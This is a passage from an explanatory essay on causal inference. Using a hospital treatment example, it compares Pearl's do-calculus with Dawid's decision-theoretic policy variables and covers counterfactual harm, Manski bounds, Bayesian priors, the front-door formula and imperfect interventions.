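Pearl also explains why he stopped using policy variables soon after introducing them in 1993. If the original graph already contains the causal information, extra nodes only clutter it, and an algorithm can extract whatever we need without them. Adding a policy variable for each node would increase the severity graph from three nodes and three arrows to six of each.

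Dawid answers that assumptions not drawn in the graph may go unexamined. He can also leave out interventions that are irrelevant or meaningless. The hospital can choose the drug but not how ill people are on arrival, so it needs only F_T. Pearl's version of the graph also implies what would happen if someone set severity directly, an extra assumption that the decision doesn't need. When Pearl remarks that Dawid's assumptions need checking for every decision variable, Dawid replies "of course they must!" and hopes that Pearl would check the same assumptions in his own graphs.

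### How people store causal knowledge

Pearl's next objection is psychological. Dawid describes one of his examples with four independence statements. Pearl has worked with this notation for 37 years, yet he says that however long he looks at them, he can't be sure whether he has left out a symbol. He never has this doubt about a graph. He may not know whether a particular arrow belongs there, but he can see whether the graph represents what he does know, such as that roosters do not cause the sunrise. He concludes that people store causal knowledge as a record of which variables "listen" to which others, and that we should elicit it in that form.

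Dawid thinks the four statements are easy to read once put into words. Only two of them have causal content. One is that the joint distribution of two background variables is the same with and without the intervention. The other is that the distribution of the outcome, given the treatment and one of those variables, is also the same with and without it.

Pearl's comparison is slightly unfair, because Dawid also draws graphs and takes his four statements from one. The choice is whether to include policy variables in the graph. Pearl's experience is good evidence that a graph is easier to check than a list of statements, but it isn't evidence for either kind of graph over the other.

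Pearl and Dawid also disagree about variables that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining an intervention on the moon. His graphs allow this because an arrow from X to Y means that Y "listens to" X or, more formally, that Y is a function of X and other factors. Dawid finds the metaphor of listening obscure and doesn't think that functions make it clearer. He designed his own theory for the effects of actions, but doesn't claim that this is the only meaning of causality. For other cases, he suggests looking for relationships that stay the same across settings other than interventions, such as different cities. For example, the same probabilities of Mendelian inheritance apply to every mating, and Newton's laws apply to the moon and the tides as well as to a falling apple.

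A reader of Gelman's blog raised the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, as a harder case to represent with arrows. With temperature fixed, we can set the volume and measure the pressure, or set the pressure and measure the volume. A DAG has to make one of the three variables depend on the others, so different experiments need different graphs, although the law stays the same. Another reader saw nothing wrong with describing different experiments differently. That seems right for someone planning a particular experiment, but Dawid's suggestion fits the law better, because the relationship that stays constant has no direction.

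None of this affects the hospital example, because the hospital can choose which drug to give. Gelman's own doubts about do() begin with variables such as body weight, which people can change in several ways, some healthier than others.

### Questions about what would have happened

Pearl's last objection is that Dawid's framework excludes counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's recovery. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) had similarly found that ordinary influence diagrams (graphs of decisions, uncertain events and payoffs) are adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactual reasoning, which matters in legal argument.

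Dawid replies that structural causal models answer such questions only with "unresolvable ambiguities". Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model in which the duration of a headache depends on its severity, the dose of aspirin and a noise factor ε. They then change the equation to use 1/ε instead of ε whenever the dose is below one unit. Since ε and 1/ε have the same distribution, no survey or trial could distinguish the two versions. Suppose one unit is one tablet, and someone who took half a tablet had a headache 10 per cent longer than is typical for that severity and dose. The original equation implies that if she had taken two tablets, her headache would have been 10 per cent longer than is typical for two tablets, while the changed equation implies that it would have been 9 per cent shorter.

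This ambiguity matters because Pearl wants to use counterfactuals to choose treatments as well as to look back. In a 2022 post on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he told Gelman that he goes from average effects to individual ones, and he and Scott Mueller have proposed a method of personalised decision-making on this basis. Dawid called the idea "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

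*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) illustrates the dispute with a type of patient who recovers with probability 0.49 if treated and 0.21 if not. Dawid and Senn would treat all such patients, because no other policy based on the same information leads to more recoveries.

Mueller and Pearl ask what share of patients would recover only if treated, and what share would recover only if untreated. They call these the probability of benefit and the probability of harm. A trial shows that benefit exceeds harm by 0.28, but harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21, so benefit could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49.

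| Out of 100 patients | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21 | 0 |
| Recover only if treated | 28 | 49 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 21 |
| Do not recover either way | 51 | 30 |

If harming one patient counts as much as benefiting another, only the difference of 0.28 matters, and both sides recommend treatment. Suppose instead a doctor counts each harm three times as much as each benefit. Treatment is still worthwhile in the middle column, where its value is 0.28. In the right-hand column its value is 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor would refuse to treat, and 21 of every 100 patients would recover instead of 49. The advice changes whenever the weight on harm is above 0.49/0.21, about 2.3.

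Dawid and Senn find it hard to call a rule ethical if it reduces the number of recoveries. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the same point about deaths, and disputes the claim that the counterfactual approach naturally matches medical ethics and the law. A doctor might still feel that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. But this way of counting harm depends on which option we treat as normal. If the treatment were already standard, stopping it would "harm" the 49 patients who recover only with it. Probability calculations cannot determine how much weight to give harm, but a doctor who gives it a weight of three has to know whether its probability is above 0.14, which the trial cannot show.

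Mueller and Pearl narrow the range by adding records of patients who chose for themselves. Suppose that out of 1,000 such patients, 700 take the treatment and 490 of them recover, while 300 decline it and 210 of them recover. According to the trial, 490 would recover if all 1,000 were treated. All 490 are accounted for by the 700 who take the treatment, so none of the 300 who decline would recover on it. By the same reasoning, none of the 700 would recover without it. The probability of harm is therefore exactly 0.21, which we could not learn from the trial alone. Mueller and Pearl conclude from an example of this type that a counterfactual approach is "vital".

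*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* (2024) objects that only the counterfactual analysis used the extra records, although an ordinary decision-maker can use them too. Among patients who would decline the treatment, 70 per cent recover without it and none recover with it, so the hospital should ask patients what they would choose and follow that choice. Under this policy, 700 of 1,000 patients recover, compared with 490 if everyone is treated, and the hospital doesn't need to calculate a probability of harm.

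The rejoinder proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. Dawid and Senn's formulas suggest why. When patients are divided by some characteristic, such as whether they would choose the treatment, the lowest possible probability of harm is above zero only if the treatment lowers the recovery rate in at least one group, and an ordinary comparison of averages would reveal that group.

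The two sides would still disagree about an unconscious patient, who cannot say what they would choose. Dawid and Senn would treat, because 0.49 is more than 0.21, while a doctor who weighted harm three times as heavily as benefit would not.

Suppose a patient dies after treatment and the family sues. From the trial alone, the probability that the patient would have survived without the treatment could be anywhere from zero to 21/51, or 41 per cent. A court may have to decide what to make of this range, but the hospital does not need it to choose a treatment.

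### Power, convenience and clarity

Saying that the do-operator is needed may mean that other notations cannot express the same claims, that they take more work, or that they make assumptions harder to see. The do-operator is not needed to express claims about interventions, as Pearl conceded to Dawid. Twin models can also represent counterfactuals if the two copies share individual characteristics.

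Mlodozeniec and colleagues also cite a theorem, summarising it as showing that causal queries always reduce to purely probabilistic ones. This summary is easy to misread, because the theorem is about how hard the reasoning is to compute. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, compare formal languages for reasoning about probabilities with versions that can also express what would happen under an intervention. They ask how hard it is for a computer to work out whether a set of statements is consistent, or whether a conclusion follows from it. They prove that we can translate any such problem from the causal language into the matching probabilistic one without making it essentially harder. If the statements contain only sums of probabilities, both versions are as hard as ordinary true-or-false logic. If they contain products or conditional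 probabilities, both are as hard as reasoning about polynomials in real numbers.

Suppose half of all patients take a drug, 10 per cent of them recover, and someone claims that 90 per cent would recover if everyone took it. Let R be an ordinary variable that equals 1 for patients who would recover on the drug and 0 for the rest. Among the half who took it, 90 per cent did not recover, so at least 45 per cent of all patients have R = 0. If the claim were true, that figure would be 10 per cent, so the claim contradicts the data. We found the contradiction with ordinary probability, but we had to add R to the model first.

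The theorem shows that adding causal statements to a probabilistic language makes reasoning in it no harder in the worst case. It doesn't establish which notation makes a typical problem quicker to solve, nor does it mean that we can calculate causal effects from observational probabilities. Mossé and colleagues stress that probabilities leave causal facts heavily underdetermined, and that the causal languages remain more expressive. In the example, the data are compatible with any recovery rate from 5 to 55 per cent if everyone took the drug.

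Whether do() is convenient depends on the problem. For a system with a few variables and a known graph, do() is shorter than writing out a second copy of the system, and the do-calculus can find formulas automatically when some variables are hidden. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a casino game in which a player rolls a die with no highest number, draws that many cards and compares their total with the dealer's. A graph would need infinitely many nodes for the cards, but a short program can describe the whole game, and we can change one line to see what would happen if the roll were always six.

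Clarity is the hardest to judge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that a joint model makes the assumptions "crystal clear", because we have to write down how the two settings are related. But a modeller can write down a wrong assumption, as in the prostaglandin example. With Pearl's graphs, the risk is instead that a reader sees three arrows and overlooks what they imply about interventions. Neither Pearl nor Dawid offers any evidence about which mistake is more common. Researchers could collect some without much difficulty by giving two groups of analysts the same description of a hospital, asking one group for a causal graph and the other for a graph with policy variables, and counting how many in each group recommend the wrong drug.

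## Hidden common causes: what each approach can still conclude

In the severity story, we could work out the effect of each drug because the hospital had recorded how ill the patients were. Now suppose it loses those records. We would then know only that 216 of the 400 patients on T = 1 recovered and 184 did not, and that 250 of the 450 on T = 0 recovered and 200 did not. A hidden factor U, perhaps severity or several things at once, influences both treatment and recovery. The arrows are U → T, U → Y and T → Y.

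Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls this a bow pattern because the hidden link forms an arc over the arrow from treatment to outcome. The do-calculus cannot remove the do() here. Rule 2 works only if we condition on the common cause, as we did with severity, but nobody recorded U. Rule 3 doesn't apply because T affects Y. Since the rules are complete, the effect is not identifiable.

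### How far the answer could vary

If everyone had received T = 1, the 400 patients who did receive it would have had the same 216 recoveries (assuming it makes no difference who chose the drug). Nobody knows how the other 450 would have done. Let q1 be the rate at which they would have recovered on T = 1, and let q0 be the rate at which the 400 patients on T = 1 would have recovered on T = 0. Then

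P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 216/850 + (450/850) q1

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 250/850 + (400/850) q0

Both unknown rates lie between 0 and 1, so the recovery rate is between 0.254 and 0.784 if everyone gets T = 1, and between 0.294 and 0.765 if everyone gets T = 0. We can't narrow these ranges without another assumption, because for any values of q1 and q0 we could invent a hidden factor that produces them and still fits the four numbers. Either treatment may be better, since T = 1 could lead to 489 more recoveries per 1,000 patients than T = 0, or to 511 fewer.

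The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. When the treatment and the outcome each have two values, the range for the difference between the treatments is always exactly 1 wide. Without data it would be 2 wide, so the records halve it. But the range always includes zero, so with this graph, no table of treatments and recoveries can prove that one treatment is better, however many patients it covers.

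Recovering the severity records would not help if other hidden factors might remain. We could calculate separate bounds for mild and severe cases, but their weighted average would equal the earlier bounds.

### What the data determine and what the decision needs

A Bayesian can still build the twin model for this graph and calculate a recovery rate for each drug. Lattimore and Rohde explain where the answer comes from by separating two quantities. Ω is the set of probabilities for the four combinations of treatment and recovery, which the data determine. Ψ is the set of recovery rates under each intervention, which the decision needs. Both depend on the hidden factor, but in different ways. The prediction for a new patient is

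P(y* | t*, D) = ∫∫ P(y* | t*, Ψ) P(Ψ | Ω) P(Ω | D) dΩ dΨ.

The records D appear only in the last factor. The middle factor, P(Ψ | Ω), describes what we believe about the interventions once we know the table exactly, and no further records of this kind can change it. In the hospital example, this factor is our prior for q1 and q0. With 850,000 patients instead of 850, the standard error of the share 216/850 would fall from 0.015 to 0.0005, but we would learn nothing more about q1.

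Lattimore and Rohde add that P(Ψ | Ω) may equal P(Ψ), in which case the data would not help with the decision. This seems too pessimistic for their own example. The 850 records show that at least 25.4 per cent of patients would recover on T = 1, so they are useful to anyone whose prior allowed a lower rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more balanced account, in which Bayesians can learn about an unidentifiable quantity but generally can't remove all the uncertainty, even with unlimited data.

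### Should a default prior decide?

If we know nothing about q1 and q0, it is tempting to set both to 0.5. The predicted recovery rates are then

T = 1: (216 + 225)/850 = 0.519

T = 0: (250 + 200)/850 = 0.529

so T = 0 is slightly better. Uniform priors on q1 and q0 give the same two averages, with a 48 per cent chance that T = 1 is actually the better drug.

By the usual decision rule, someone who really expects half of each group to recover should choose T = 0. But the choice depends heavily on that 0.5. If both rates are 0.7 instead, T = 1 is better, by 0.625 to 0.624. The recommendation changes from T = 0 to T = 1 at 0.68.

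The default also favours drugs according to how many patients took them. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 700 patients and drug B to 150, and 60 per cent of each group recovered. Filling in the unknown outcomes with 0.5 gives a recovery rate of 0.582 for A and 0.518 for B, so A ranks higher only because more patients took it. If 40 per cent of each group had recovered, B would rank higher because fewer patients took it. A hospital shouldn't choose a drug on this basis unless someone can justify the 0.5.

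A vaguer prior doesn't solve the problem. Saporta (2026), in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes*, warns that priors on hidden factors can look uninformative but contain a lot of information. For example, a modeller might give U 1,000 equally common values and draw the treatment rate and both recovery rates for each value independently and uniformly. With so many values, the differences average out, so P(y | t) and P(y | do(T = t)) typically differ by only about half a percentage point. The modeller has accidentally almost ruled out confounding.

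Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, use a prior that rules out no possibility. When the recorded variables have finitely many values, we can replace any hidden factor with a finite list of patient types. Here there are eight types, because a patient may take either drug when left alone and may respond to the two drugs in any of four ways. Bellot and Dhir's prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for proportions, over the shares of these types.

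The 250 patients who recovered on T = 0, for example, are a mixture of those who would recover on either drug and those who would recover only on T = 0. The records show the size of this group but not the share of each type, so each share keeps its prior average of one half. The same is true of the other three groups, so q1 and q0 again average 0.5, and the predicted recovery rates are again 0.519 and 0.529.

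The two priors give the same averages but different uncertainty. With unlimited data in the same proportions, a uniform prior on q1 gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.267 to 0.770 for the recovery rate on T = 1. The prior on patient types, with all its weights set to 1, gives 0.313 to 0.725, and the records give no reason to prefer either interval.

### Using a Bayesian model to find bounds

Bellot and Dhir avoid this difficulty by using the posterior's whole range instead of its average. They prove that, as the data grow, the posterior converges to the prior restricted to models that fit the observational distribution. Since the prior gives some probability to every model, the ends of the range converge to the correct bounds. The prior still determines the posterior's shape between those bounds. A 95 per cent interval cuts off the ends, so it could miss the true value no matter how many records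 we had.

One paper trained a neural network on simulated datasets to produce the posterior directly, and tested it on systems with two variables. The network's intervals averaged 0.70 wide with 10 records and 0.63 with 400. An older sampling method's intervals narrowed from 0.92 to 0.63, but it took about 1.5 seconds per dataset with 400 records, compared with 25 milliseconds for the network. *IV-ICL*, another paper from 2026, takes a similar approach and points out its main weakness, which is that such a network covers only the possibilities its prior covers.

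*IV-ICL* deals with instruments. An instrument is a variable, such as random assignment in a trial, that affects the outcome only through the treatment people actually take. Adding one to the bow pattern does not make the effect identifiable, but it can narrow the bounds, sometimes to a single number.

Saporta simulates an extreme case in which a coin toss assigns each participant to take a drug or not, but 55 per cent do as they are told and 45 per cent do the opposite. Everyone who takes the drug as instructed recovers, and nobody else does. The drug cures the 55 per cent who take it when told to but not the 45 per cent who take it when told not to, so these must be different people. Together they make up the whole population, so giving everyone the drug would cure exactly 55 per cent.

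The do-calculus has no formula for this graph, because a formula would have to work for every table that fits it, and most tables leave the effect uncertain. Saporta's Bayesian method uses the actual numbers, and with 1,000 simulated participants, most of its posterior probability is close to 0.55. Calculating bounds can therefore still be worthwhile when an effect is not identifiable.

### Partial knowledge

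More often the bounds are wide. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026) says that bounds on the chance of benefit often run from well below one half to nearly one, and adopts a Bayesian model partly for this reason. But if wide bounds are correct, any extra precision must come from the prior or other modelling assumptions, and is only as trustworthy as they are.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) recommends starting with weak assumptions and watching how the bounds tighten as we add stronger ones. It uses Manski's idea of a trade-off between how informative a conclusion is and how credible it is.

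This works well for the hospital. Suppose the doctors remember that they tended to give T = 1 to sicker patients, although they have no record of who was sick. It is then reasonable to assume that the 450 patients on T = 0 would have done at least as well on T = 1 as the 400 who received it, so q1 is at least 0.54. Similarly, the 400 would have done no better on T = 0 than the 450 did, so q0 is at most 0.556. The bounds become

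T = 1: 0.540 to 0.784

T = 0: 0.294 to 0.556

Choosing T = 1 loses at most about 16 recoveries per 1,000 patients and could gain as many as 489. Most hospitals would choose T = 1 based on these bounds, even though the effect is not identifiable.

If the doctors are only 80 per cent sure of their memory, the bounds return to their original values, because they must cover the case in which the doctors are wrong. A Bayesian model can include the 80 per cent as a probability. If we spread our beliefs evenly over the permitted values of q1 and q0 when the doctors are right, and over all values when they are wrong, the average recovery rates are 0.633 for T = 1 and 0.446 for T = 0. Lattimore and Rohde see the ability to use assumptions that are probably or approximately true as one of the main benefits of the Bayesian approach.

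### The front-door formula

Some graphs with a hidden common cause do allow an exact answer. One example uses the full table and the story in which Z records whether a patient's fever broke, with two changes. First, doctors no longer choose drugs according to pharmacy stock, so a hidden factor U, such as general fitness, may influence both the choice of drug and recovery. Second, the drugs affect recovery only through the fever. The arrows are now T → Z → Y, U → T and U → Y.

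Pearl showed in 1995 that we can identify the effect of T on Y if Z meets three conditions, known as the front-door criterion:

1. Every directed path from T to Y passes through Z.
2. No back-door path connects T and Z.
3. T blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

He works out the effect of the drug on fever and the effect of fever on recovery, then joins them.

P(z | do(t)) = P(z | t) (Rule 2)

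P(y | do(z)) = Σ_t′ P(y | t′, z) P(t′) (back-door formula)

Rule 2 applies in the first line because, once we remove the arrow out of T, the only path from T to Z runs through Y, where two arrows meet. In the second line, T has the same role that severity had earlier, because it blocks the path from fever back through the drug and U to recovery.

Joining the two takes an unusual step. Ordinary probability gives

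P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(z | do(t)) P(y | do(t), z),

and no rule directly removes do(t) from the last factor. Pearl therefore adds a second do() before removing any. He uses Rule 2 in reverse to replace the observation z with an action that sets it. Rule 3 then lets him drop do(t), because the drug makes no difference to recovery once someone has fixed the course of the fever. The result is the front-door formula:

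P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(z | t) Σ_t′ P(y | t′, z) P(t′)

Here t is the treatment the hospital sets, and t′ runs over the treatments that past patients received.

For the 850 patients, the inner sum is 0.25 × 0.529 + 0.50 × 0.471 = 0.368 if the fever persists and 0.80 × 0.529 + 0.90 × 0.471 = 0.847 if it breaks. Weighting these by how often each drug breaks a fever gives

T = 0: 0.444 × 0.368 + 0.556 × 0.847 = 0.634

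T = 1: 0.90 × 0.368 + 0.10 × 0.847 = 0.416

In the new story, T = 0 is better by 22 percentage points, compared with less than two in the original fever story. Among patients whose fever took the same course, those on T = 1 recovered more often. In the original story this was because T = 1 had a second benefit, but in the new one it is because fitter patients received T = 1.

*Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (2026) derives the same formula without a hypothetical intervention on the fever. It conditions on the treatment a patient would have received without interference, which Dawid calls T*. Given T* and the course of the fever, recovery does not depend on whether anyone intervened. The 450 patients with T* = 0 therefore keep their own recovery rates, 0.25 if the fever persists and 0.80 if it does not. On T = 1 their fever would persist 90 per cent of the time, so q1 =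 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.305.

The same sum gave q0 in the severity story, where the 400 patients on T = 1 kept their severity but were assigned the recovery rates of T = 0. The values of q1 and q0 are swapped between the two stories, which leads to opposite drug recommendations.

| Assumption | q1 | q0 | Everyone gets T = 1 | Everyone gets T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is severity, no other common cause | 0.722 | 0.305 | 0.636 | 0.438 |
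| Z is fever, no common cause | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Z is fever, hidden common cause, no direct effect | 0.305 | 0.722 | 0.416 | 0.634 |
| Hidden common cause, default prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.529 |

### The Bayesian version

The twin model for the front-door graph has parameters for the distribution of U, for how U affects treatment and for how U affects recovery. The data can't determine these separately. U may also have many values, which would make the posterior hard to calculate directly.

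Lattimore and Rohde solve this by changing the parameters. In terms of the hospital, let R(t, z) be the share of all patients who would receive t when left alone and would recover if their fever took course z. To calculate it from the full model we would need to sum over U, but we can also treat it as a parameter in its own right. The probability of a record with T = t, Z = z and Y = 1 is then

P(z | t) R(t, z),

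and the recovery rate when the hospital gives everyone t* is

Σ_z P(z | t*) [R(0, z) + R(1, z)].

Both expressions contain the same parameters, and U no longer appears in either. But in the bow pattern, the records depend on Ω and the decision on Ψ. Of the 850 patients, 50 took T = 0, had a persistent fever and recovered. Dividing 50/850 by P(Z = 0 | T = 0) = 0.444 gives R(0, 0) = 0.132. With uniform priors on P(t), P(z | t) and P(y | t, z), the predicted recovery rates are 0.629 for T = 0 and 0.417 for T = 1, close to the formula's results.

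Lattimore and Rohde call the key expression purely probabilistic but "distinctly Pearlian", and acknowledge that researchers discovered the front-door result with the do-calculus. They know of no systematic and practical way to find such parameters within the Bayesian approach, though they suggest adapting the algorithms that search for do-calculus formulas. This is an advantage of the do-calculus, because a Bayesian who missed the change of parameters would face a difficult calculation and might not realise that the data could settle the question.

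Once we have the formula, the Bayesian version is more useful because its posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Pearl's analysis assumes a sample so large that we can ignore chance. For the 850 patients, the 22-point advantage of T = 0 has a standard error of about two points, so chance matters little.

### When the front-door conditions fail

A wrong graph is a much bigger problem. If T = 1 also affects recovery other than through fever, we have to add the arrow T → Y. The graph then contains the bow pattern again, and the bounds are wide even though we recorded the fever.

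Pearl's own example has the same weakness. He suggests using tar deposits in the lungs to estimate the effect of smoking on lung cancer when a hidden gene might cause both nicotine cravings and cancer. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, note that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that the hidden factors might also affect tar deposits. They say such concerns are the main reason the front-door method has received little attention. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures* (2026) covers graphs in which hidden factors also affect the intermediate variable.

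Breum and colleagues list a few real applications. One study asked whether mobile stroke units, which treat patients before they reach hospital, improve recovery three months later. Nobody had recorded how staff decided whether to wait for the unit, so the researchers used the time until patients received clot-dissolving treatment as the intermediate variable. That choice is plausible if the units help only by saving time. Another study asked whether chronic pain increases deaths through opioid prescriptions. Pain could easily shorten lives in other ways, but under different assumptions the front-door formula still gives the part of the effect that passes through the prescriptions, which would be useful to someone setting prescribing rules. The hospital needs the total effect of each drug, so the formula is right for it only if the drugs affect recovery only through the intermediate variable.

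When no formula exists, a causal graph can still help researchers decide what to measure or which experiment to run. In Pearl's example, researchers want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease. They can't set people's cholesterol directly, but they can randomise their diets. Randomising diet identifies the effect of cholesterol if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and no hidden factor influences both cholesterol and heart disease. If such a factor might exist, researchers would also need to measure something through which cholesterol affects heart disease.

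## Actions that do more than set the treatment

Suppose everyone agrees that Z is severity and that treatment and recovery have no other common cause. The graph and the 850 records then determine P(y | do(T = 1)), but the hospital could still choose the wrong drug, because it can only order a treatment and cannot carry out do(T = 1) exactly. Some patients will turn out to be allergic, the pharmacy may run short, and the staff who give the drug may have less practice with it than those who gave it before. The order may therefore not fix the treatment for every patient and, unlike do(T = 1), it may directly change other things too.

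### Policies that leave the drug open

Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, sort interventions by what replaces the usual mechanism for a variable X. An atomic intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to a constant. A conditional intervention makes X depend on other variables by a fixed rule, and a stochastic intervention gives X a new probability distribution.

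Banning cigarettes completely would be an atomic intervention, but a government is more likely to raise taxes and enforce the age limit. Correa and Bareinboim therefore consider a policy that reduces smoking among people under 21 by 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of a group of teenagers smoke now, 3 per cent would smoke under the policy, but the policy doesn't determine which ones. To illustrate a conditional intervention, they describe a school where motivated students sign up for tutoring. The school plans to make tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and stop offering it to anyone else, so tutoring would depend on grades instead of motivation.

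The hospital would need a policy of this kind if it had only 400 courses of T = 1. In the severity story, let π_z be the share of patients in group z who get T = 1. The recovery rate is then

Σ_z P(z) [π_z P(Y = 1 | T = 1, z) + (1 − π_z) P(Y = 1 | T = 0, z)].

Each course of T = 1 adds 0.25 expected recoveries if it goes to a severe case and 0.10 if it goes to a mild one. Assigning the 400 courses by lottery would lead to about 452 recoveries among 850 patients. The doctors gave 360 courses to severe cases and 40 to mild ones, which led to 466 recoveries. Giving all 400 to severe cases would lead to 472.

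A randomised trial is also a stochastic intervention. If a coin toss decided each patient's drug, about 54 per cent of all patients would recover. Among those who got T = 1, 63.6 per cent would recover, the same as under do(T = 1). Correa and Bareinboim use this connection to relate the do-operator to their wider class of interventions.

Correa and Bareinboim's σ-calculus has three rules modelled on those of the do-calculus, but Rules 2 and 3 replace one policy with another. If we can replace the new policy with the idle one throughout, we can calculate the new policy's effect from the observational distribution. The new policy may add arrows, as when tutoring starts to depend on grades, so we have to check the independences in the graphs for both policies. They say that Pearl and Robins overlooked this in a classic 1995 example and reached a wrong conclusion.

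The new graph must not contain a cycle. This rules out choosing a drug according to whether the patient's fever later breaks, if the drug affects the fever.

### When the order also changes Z

Now suppose that an order does fix the drug but may affect Z in other ways. Let a be the share of patients with Z = 1 if the hospital orders T = 1 for everyone, and b the share if it orders T = 0. If the four recovery rates in the table stay the same, the advantage of T = 1 is

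(0.50 + 0.40a) − (0.25 + 0.55b) = 0.25 + 0.40a − 0.55b.

The common-cause and intermediate-variable cases are two points on this formula. With a = b = 0.341, T = 1 is better by 0.199. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.556, it is worse by 0.016. The choice changes where

b = 0.455 + 0.727a,

and T = 0 is better only when b is above this line. If b is below 0.455 or a is above 0.75, T = 1 is better whatever the other share is. T = 0 can win only if Z = 1 is at least 25 percentage points more common under T = 0 than under T = 1.

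The formula can give other results even when the causal story about past patients stays the same. In the fever story, suppose the order for T = 1 comes with a new rule that nurses must give fluids early, which helps more fevers break. Raising a from 0.10 to 0.14, or from 40 to 56 broken fevers among 400 patients, is enough to make T = 1 the better choice. But the hospital could also give early fluids with T = 0, so it should consider that option before crediting the gain to T = 1.

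Suppose that in the severity story, T = 0 is a tablet that family doctors can prescribe, while T = 1 requires a hospital bed. If the hospital chose T = 0, patients would start treatment sooner, while more cases are still mild. T = 0 would be better if the share of mild cases rose above 70 per cent.

| Story | a | b | Everyone gets T = 1 | Everyone gets T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, surgical order | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.636 | 0.438 |
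| Fever, surgical order | 0.10 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Fever, T = 1 comes with early fluids | 0.20 | 0.556 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| Severity, T = 0 starts earlier | 0.341 | 0.80 | 0.636 | 0.690 |

The reason for the change in Z matters. If 80 per cent of patients were mild cases only because the severe ones had gone to another hospital, the recovery rate on T = 0 would still be 0.690, but nobody would be healthier. The hospital would have to count the patients who left as well.

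### The same drug, given differently

The records for T = 1 describe only the treatment that those 400 patients received. Suppose it is an infusion that needs careful adjustment, and specialist nurses gave it to all of them. If the hospital orders it for everyone, less experienced staff will have to give it too. "T = 1" then covers two versions of the treatment, and we have records only of the version given by specialists.

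If the new version lowers recovery by 0.20 in both severity groups, the rates become 0.30 for severe cases and 0.70 for mild ones. The overall rate is

0.30 × 0.659 + 0.70 × 0.341 = 0.436,

compared with 0.438 for T = 0. The poorer delivery just reverses the choice, even though the graph, the records and the mix of patients are all the same as before. If the specialists could still treat 400 patients and only the other 450 got the poorer version, its recovery rates would have to be about 0.38 lower before T = 0 became the better order.

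The margin is much smaller in the fever story, where T = 0 is ahead by only 0.016. If T = 0 were delivered slightly worse than in the past, so that two fewer patients per 100 recovered, T = 1 would be better.

### How to write these changes down

Dawid points out that a missing arrow from F_T to Y in an augmented graph represents the assumption that the intervention affects recovery only through the treatment. If the treatment may be delivered less well under the intervention, we add that arrow, and Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T) no longer follows from the graph. If the intervention may change Z directly, we add F_T → Z, and the graph no longer implies Z ⊥ F_T in the severity story or Z ⊥ F_T | T in the fever story.

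In a twin model, we stop sharing a parameter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also define a more general form of do-notation, do(X := g*), which gives X new parents and a new distribution g* conditional on them. The other factors stay the same, so if the order affects Z or Y directly, we need a second intervention on that variable.

| What the order changes in the severity story | Augmented graph | Twin model | Generalised do-notation |
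|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases get T = 1 first | New value of F_T, "severe cases first" | New rule for T* given Z* | do(T := new rule given Z) |
| More patients are mild cases | Add F_T → Z | Separate γ for the new patient | Also do(Z := new distribution) |
| Staff deliver T = 1 less well | Add F_T → Y | Separate ψ for the new patient on T = 1 | Also do(Y := new distribution given T and Z) |

None of these notations provides the new patient's recovery rates. If those rates are unrelated to the old ones, the 850 records don't help estimate them. A twin model can include a weaker link, such as a new rate equal to the old rate minus an unknown loss δ. The overall recovery rate then depends only on the expected value of δ, and T = 1 is better as long as that value is below 0.199. A manager who thinks any loss from 0 to 0.30 is equally likely expects a loss of 0.15, which gives a recovery rate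 of 0.486 for T = 1, so the manager should still choose it. A small pilot with the regular staff would estimate δ better than the manager's guess.

### Is the surgical assumption justified?

In his 2022 reply to Pearl, Dawid argues that anyone who models an intervention by replacing an equation with a constant should show that this describes how the world behaves. He is not aware of any attention "ever being paid to this basic requirement".

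Correa and Bareinboim's calculus relaxes only part of the assumption behind idealised interventions such as a total smoking ban. The new policy need not fix X, but every mechanism that the analyst has not marked as changed must stay the same. They offer the calculus as a mathematical answer to the intense debate about such interventions, but that claim is too sweeping.

Dawid's framework also starts from ideal interventions. In his 2014 overview, he defines the policy variable "assuming intervention is perfectly successful". His 2020 analysis of causal graphs leaves out randomised policies and those that respond to what doctors have already learned about a patient, and he says such policies need further work.

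Some departures from the ideal make little difference. If one patient in ten were allergic to T = 1 and got T = 0 instead, the recovery rate in the severity story would fall from 0.636 to between 0.611 and 0.626, depending on how ill the allergic patients were. Even the lower rate is far above 0.438.

Pearl insists that do(X = x) can have a meaning even if nobody can physically intervene on X. This is a reasonable defence of the operator as a mathematical definition. It also means that a hospital cannot assume its order will have the effect of do(T = 1) just because that effect has a precise value in the model.

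### Dawid and Shpitser on restricted interventions

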